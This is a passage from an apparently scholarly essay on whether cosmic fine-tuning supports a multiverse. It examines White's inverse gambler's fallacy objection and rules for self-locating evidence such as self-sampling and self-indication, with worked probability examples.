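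Palonen (2008), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, had objected a decade earlier to treating what we observe about our universe purely as background information, because it is not independent of the theories under comparison. Even a theory that derived the measured value would raise a problem. Suppose that elegance alone favors M over such a theory by 5 to 1. If White is right, M gave our universe a 10 in 1,000 chance of permitting life, whereas the rival theory guaranteed that it would. This reduces the odds to 0.05 to 1. The measurement reduces them by a further factor of 10, to 0.005 to 1, leaving M with the same 0.5 percent it had before physicists discovered the fine-tuning. On Bradley's view, a large enough multiverse made it nearly certain that we would find ourselves in a life-friendly universe. The odds then stay at 5 to 1 until the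 measurement reduces them to 0.5 to 1, and M ends up with Friederich's 33 percent.

Friederich could refuse to ask how probable it was that our universe would permit life, because the question requires the strange standpoint of someone who does not yet know that it does. But priors based on elegance alone do not reflect that our universe permits life. If we add that fact, we have to decide how strongly it favors one theory over the other. If we say that the priors already reflect it, we need to explain why they should stay the same when we discover how few values of the constants permit life.

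In *Problems with Priors*, Friederich argues that the gambler's charge is hard to judge because the background knowledge in the standard argument is ambiguous. The new argument's background information seems ambiguous too. "Our universe permits life" may be a claim about this particular universe, which could have been barren, or about whichever universe we live in, which must permit life. Friederich's assumption about the priors is much easier to defend on the second reading, but White would insist on the first.

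## Do rules for reasoning from one's own existence settle the matter?

White restated his objection in the first person in 2003 because the name α had caused trouble. To illustrate the problem, Isaacs and colleagues imagine universes with labels on the outside that nobody inside can read. Either Universe One exists alone or Universe Two exists as well. Roger lives in Universe One and names his universe α. Universe One had a 1/n chance of permitting life whether or not Universe Two existed. But Roger can't tell that α is Universe One, so he can't assume that his prior probability for "α permits life" should also be 1/n.

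How a name is assigned can matter. Suppose that "β" names Universe One if that universe has life or is the only one, and otherwise names Universe Two. β is then more likely to have life if there are two universes than if there is only one, although neither universe affects the other. α may be a little like β, since Roger could only have named a universe that had life.

White's new question was whether other universes make it more likely that *I* would observe a life-friendly universe. If my colleagues are rolling dice too, someone is more likely to see a double six, but I am no more likely to see one. This version avoids the puzzle about names. It also turns the dispute into one about self-locating evidence (evidence about who, where or when one is), for which philosophers have proposed general rules. Isaacs and colleagues found that "I am in a universe that contains fine-tuned life" is evidence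 for a multiverse under all three of the leading rules they examined.

### Three rules and the dice

Isaacs and colleagues introduce the rules with three equally probable worlds. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out World 2.

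On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your world. A random person is certain to be in a black room in World 1 but has a 2/3 chance of being in one in World 3, so World 1 gets a probability of 3/5. On the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to favor worlds with more observers, and you should weight each world by the number of people in your situation. World 3 has two and World 1 has one, so World 3 gets 2/3. The remaining rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, depends only on whether a world contains anyone in your situation. Worlds 1 and 3 both do, so each gets 1/2.

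If each universe has a 1/36 chance of life and a universe with life contains exactly one observer, the expected number of observers is 1/36 with one universe and 100/36 with 100. Self-indication therefore favors 100 universes by 100 to 1. For self-sampling, the random pick makes no difference, because all the observers are in the same position. But your existence rules out worlds with no observers, which are much more likely if there is only one universe. As with the double sixes, the probability of at least one observer is 0.028 with one universe and 0.94 with 100, so self-sampling favors 100 universes by about 34 to 1.

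The table compares these results with White's, and with what each approach would give if every universe were certain to have life.

| How strongly your existence favors 100 universes over one | Chance of life is 1/36 | Life is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 34 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| White's reasoning | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Only self-sampling makes fine-tuning matter here. It gives the same 34 to 1 that the standard argument gets from just the fact that some universe permits life. White could therefore object that self-sampling reintroduces this weaker evidence in the first person. Isaacs and colleagues answer that I am surely less likely to observe anything if there are no observers. But someone who takes the existence of observers for granted from the start would get 1 to 1 from self-sampling too.

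White anticipated the argument from self-indication in 2003 and objected that it would work just as well if every universe were bound to produce life. He added that fine-tuning would weaken the argument, since extra universes would then add fewer observers. Isaacs and colleagues show that this second point is mistaken, because fine-tuning reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor if there is only one universe. They accept his main objection, that any support self-indication gives to a multiverse does not come from fine-tuning. Friederich had made the same complaint about Bradley's million sleepers, and it is a good reason to think self-indication doesn't resolve the dispute over the gambler's fallacy.

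Compartmentalized conditionalization agrees with self-sampling in this simple case, but its results depend heavily on the details of what you know about yourself. If you know something about yourself that is true of only one observer in a thousand, the rule favors 100 universes over a single universe by about 95 to 1, even if life is certain everywhere, because a larger collection is more likely to contain someone like that. By this standard, reading almost any long book is overwhelming evidence for a multiverse, because more universes make it more likely that somebody reads exactly those words.

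The other two rules have awkward consequences as well. In one thought experiment, a device has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity in 2200, and humanity will otherwise spread through the universe for a billion years. Self-sampling makes it nearly certain that the device will go off, because a randomly picked human would be very unlikely to live this early in such a long history. Self-indication favors the more populous world whatever else we observe. None of the three rules is secure enough for what it implies about the multiverse to carry much weight alone.

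### Do empty universes count against a theory?

Isaacs and colleagues therefore proved two theorems that cover many possible rules at once. A case with at most two universes illustrates the first. The probability that exactly one universe has life is 1/36 (0.028) if there is only one universe and 2 × 1/36 × 35/36 (0.054) if there are two. When exactly one universe has life, its inhabitants can't tell from their evidence whether there is also an empty one. Their evidence therefore favors two universes by nearly 2 to 1, and the possibility that both have life can only increase this ratio.

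In this example the theorem covers multiverses of up to 35 universes, but the same steps also work for 100. The probability that exactly one of 100 universes has life is larger than 1/36 by a factor of

100 × (35/36)^99 ≈ 6,

so any rule that meets the theorem's conditions favors 100 universes over one by at least 6 to 1. The second theorem extends the result to multiverses of any size. It needs the further premise that our evidence would not count against a multiverse if life were certain everywhere, which Isaacs and colleagues consider less secure.

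Both theorems assume that universes are independent, as White does, and that people's evidence depends only on their own universe. They also assume that if the inhabited universes in two worlds provide the same evidence, that evidence can't favor one world over the other. White has to reject this last assumption. His 1 to 1 ratio amounts to weighting each world by the share of its universes that contain life. A world with one universe that has life and 99 barren ones then gets a hundredth of the weight of a world whose only universe has life, although the inhabitants would see the same things. White would justify this by saying that our universe might have been one of the barren ones.

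Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, rejects this reasoning with the example of a city map. Someone standing in front of a library does not trust a map less because most of the buildings on it are not libraries. Similarly, a description of ten universes, only one of which has life, is no less credible because ours might have been one of the other nine. If the description is right, ours is the one with life.

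But a map shows buildings that are already there, while White is concerned with a chance process that could have left our universe barren. Ruyant admits that the comparison is less persuasive for chances of this kind and describes a hybrid rule that gives the same result as White's argument. Under this rule, a theory keeps its prior probability as long as we appear among the outcomes it allows. We then compare those outcomes by how many observers like us they contain. We appear among the outcomes of both theories, so neither becomes more probable. The rule fits the view that each of us could have had only one origin, but Ruyant thinks nobody has to accept it without further argument.

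All three standard rules also treat the observers in a world who might be you as equally likely to be you. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known difficulty with this. If random fluctuations produce vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived observers with false memories, equal treatment suggests that you are probably one of them. Favoring some observers over others avoids this but creates puzzles about how our beliefs should follow known chances. Giving up equal treatment would not by itself save White's argument, because the theorems do not depend on it.

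### Taking our universe's existence for granted

White's model guarantees that our universe exists, while other possible universes exist only if there are many. Bradley called such a guarantee "chauvinism of the highest order". If every possible universe had the same chance of existing, ours would be 100 times as likely to exist with 100 universes as with one. In *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, Schell (2014) replies that this argument applies too widely, since it would support a multiverse even if life needed no fine-tuning.

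Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust had made a similar point in 2007 in defense of White. They held that White was right to treat the existence of our universe as background knowledge, because he was evaluating an argument from fine-tuning. Whether the existence of our universe supports a multiverse is a separate question.

Boyce's *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* develops this defense into a formal reply to Isaacs and colleagues. In Boyce's example, two coins are tossed. Heads on one creates Room 1, where Una is asleep, and heads on the other creates Room 2, where Dua is asleep. Each sleeper wakes only if two dice rolled in her room come up double six. Jane wakes and doesn't know whether she is Una or Dua. Given only the setup, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4.

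"This room exists" means that Room 1 exists if Jane is Una, and that Room 2 exists if she is Dua. Boyce calculates how probable such statements are from each context, which consists of a person, a time and a possible world, and then averages over the contexts. From Una's point of view, if Room 1 exists, Room 2 also exists with probability 1/2, since that depends on a separate coin. The same is true for Dua with the rooms swapped, so learning that this room exists raises the average probability that both rooms exist from 1/4 to 1/2. Adding that Jane is awake, and so that her dice landed double six, leaves it at 1/2, as White would expect, because the dice in one room are independent of the coin for the other.

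Boyce adapts the three standard rules to this method, and they all agree until Jane also takes into account that she is in her particular context. Self-indication, which gives every context the same weight, then leaves the probability of two rooms at 1/2, but self-sampling lowers it to 71/143, just under 1/2. Without the dice, every sleeper would be sure to wake, and self-sampling would lower it to 1/3. Boyce takes 1/2 as the starting point and concludes that Jane's context counts against two rooms and that the dice only make the drop smaller. But Jane presumably wants to know how confident she should be that there are two rooms. If she uses self-sampling, the need for a double six to wake her raises the answer from 1/3 to nearly 1/2.

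Ruyant explains why the choice of background can't settle such a question. If the priors take proper account of the background, moving a fact between the evidence and the background doesn't change the final probability. People make mistakes when they put a fact into the background and then assign priors as if the theories had agreed on how likely it was. Suppose a researcher visits a ward for lung cancer patients and meets Adam. The researcher reasons that Adam exists however common lung cancer is, and that the more common it is, the more likely he was to have it and be there. The researcher concludes that meeting Adam is evidence that most people have lung cancer. This is wrong, since everyone on the ward has it. For the researcher, "Adam" means the first patient in view. Ruyant thinks that "this universe" similarly means the universe we find ourselves in, and that the theories may disagree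 about how likely we were to find ourselves in one at all.

### Could our universe have had other constants?

Some defenders of the multiverse avoid White's objection by claiming that our universe could not have had different constants. If so, a barren universe would not have been ours, and additional universes make it more likely that ours exists. Goff argues that this defense cannot be used for the landscape multiverse of string theory and eternal inflation.

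In that theory, our universe is a region of space that stopped inflating, and random processes in the region fixed its constants. Goff compares the region to the sperm and egg from which a person develops. Just as the same embryo could have grown up differently, the same region could have ended up with constants that rule out life. If a universe's identity depended only on its constants, any two regions with the same constants would be a single universe, even if they were in different places. One could instead say that its identity depends on both its location and its constants, but then the region and the universe it becomes would have to be two different things. Goff sees no reason to believe that except to avoid the charge of committing the inverse gambler's fallacy.

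This makes a good case that our universe could have been barren, which White assumes, but it does not show that our existence is equally likely however many universes there are. Goff argues that it is, because there are infinitely many possible people and so the probability that any finite number of universes contains me is always one over infinity. But suppose there are N equally likely candidates for the single inhabitant of each universe. If life is certain and no candidate can appear twice, my chance of existing is 1/N with one universe and 100/N with 100. The ratio stays at 100 to 1 however large N becomes. If N is infinite, the comparison may be undefined, but that is no reason to think the two chances are equal. Fumagalli defends using infinitesimal probabilities when a constant has infinitely many possible values, and with those my chance of existing would still be higher with 100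 universes than with one.

### What did the discovery of fine-tuning add?

Although Ruyant rejects the this-universe objection, he doubts the multiverse argument for other reasons. The argument compares a theory meant to explain the constants with one that simply takes their values as given. A fairer rival would be a single-universe theory that also explains them, and there may be many of these that nobody has thought of yet. Ruyant accepts that the leading rules for self-locating evidence favor a multiverse, but regards them as too speculative to support it as ordinary scientific evidence could.

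Unlike Draper, Draper and Pust, Friederich includes in the background knowledge the fact that our universe permits life. Ruyant describes him as treating fine-tuning as the evidence, and objects that fine-tuning is part of the cosmological theories being compared. They disagree less than this suggests, because Friederich's evidence is the measured value of a constant. He regards the discovery of fine-tuning as a better understanding of the theories, not as new evidence, and Ruyant acknowledges that Friederich does not present the argument strictly as a Bayesian update. Ruyant also objects that the theories may differ on how likely our universe was to permit life. This objection is harder to answer because it leads back to the dispute over Friederich's priors.

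Fumagalli treats the discovery of fine-tuning as the evidence. Since we are alive, we were bound to find that the constants permit life, but physicists could have discovered that a wide range of values would do. Many were surprised that only a narrow range does. Fumagalli argues that the alternatives to chance already made life more likely than chance did, and that the discovery increases the difference.

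Whether this helps the multiverse in particular depends on the rule for self-locating evidence. Suppose you initially think it equally likely that life is certain in every universe and that it has a 1/36 chance in each. If there is only one universe, then given that you exist, the probability that the chance is 1/36 falls to 1/37, or 0.027. If there are 100 universes, self-sampling makes that probability 0.94/1.94, or 0.48. Discovering that the chance is 1/36 then favors 100 universes over one by about 18 to 1.

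On White's reasoning, the probability is also 1/37 with 100 universes, so the discovery favors neither theory. Self-indication gives 1/37 too, because 100 universes multiply the expected number of observers by 100 whether life is rare or certain. White and the defenders of self-indication disagree by a factor of 100 about how strongly our existence supports a multiverse, but they should agree that discovering fine-tuning is no further evidence for one.
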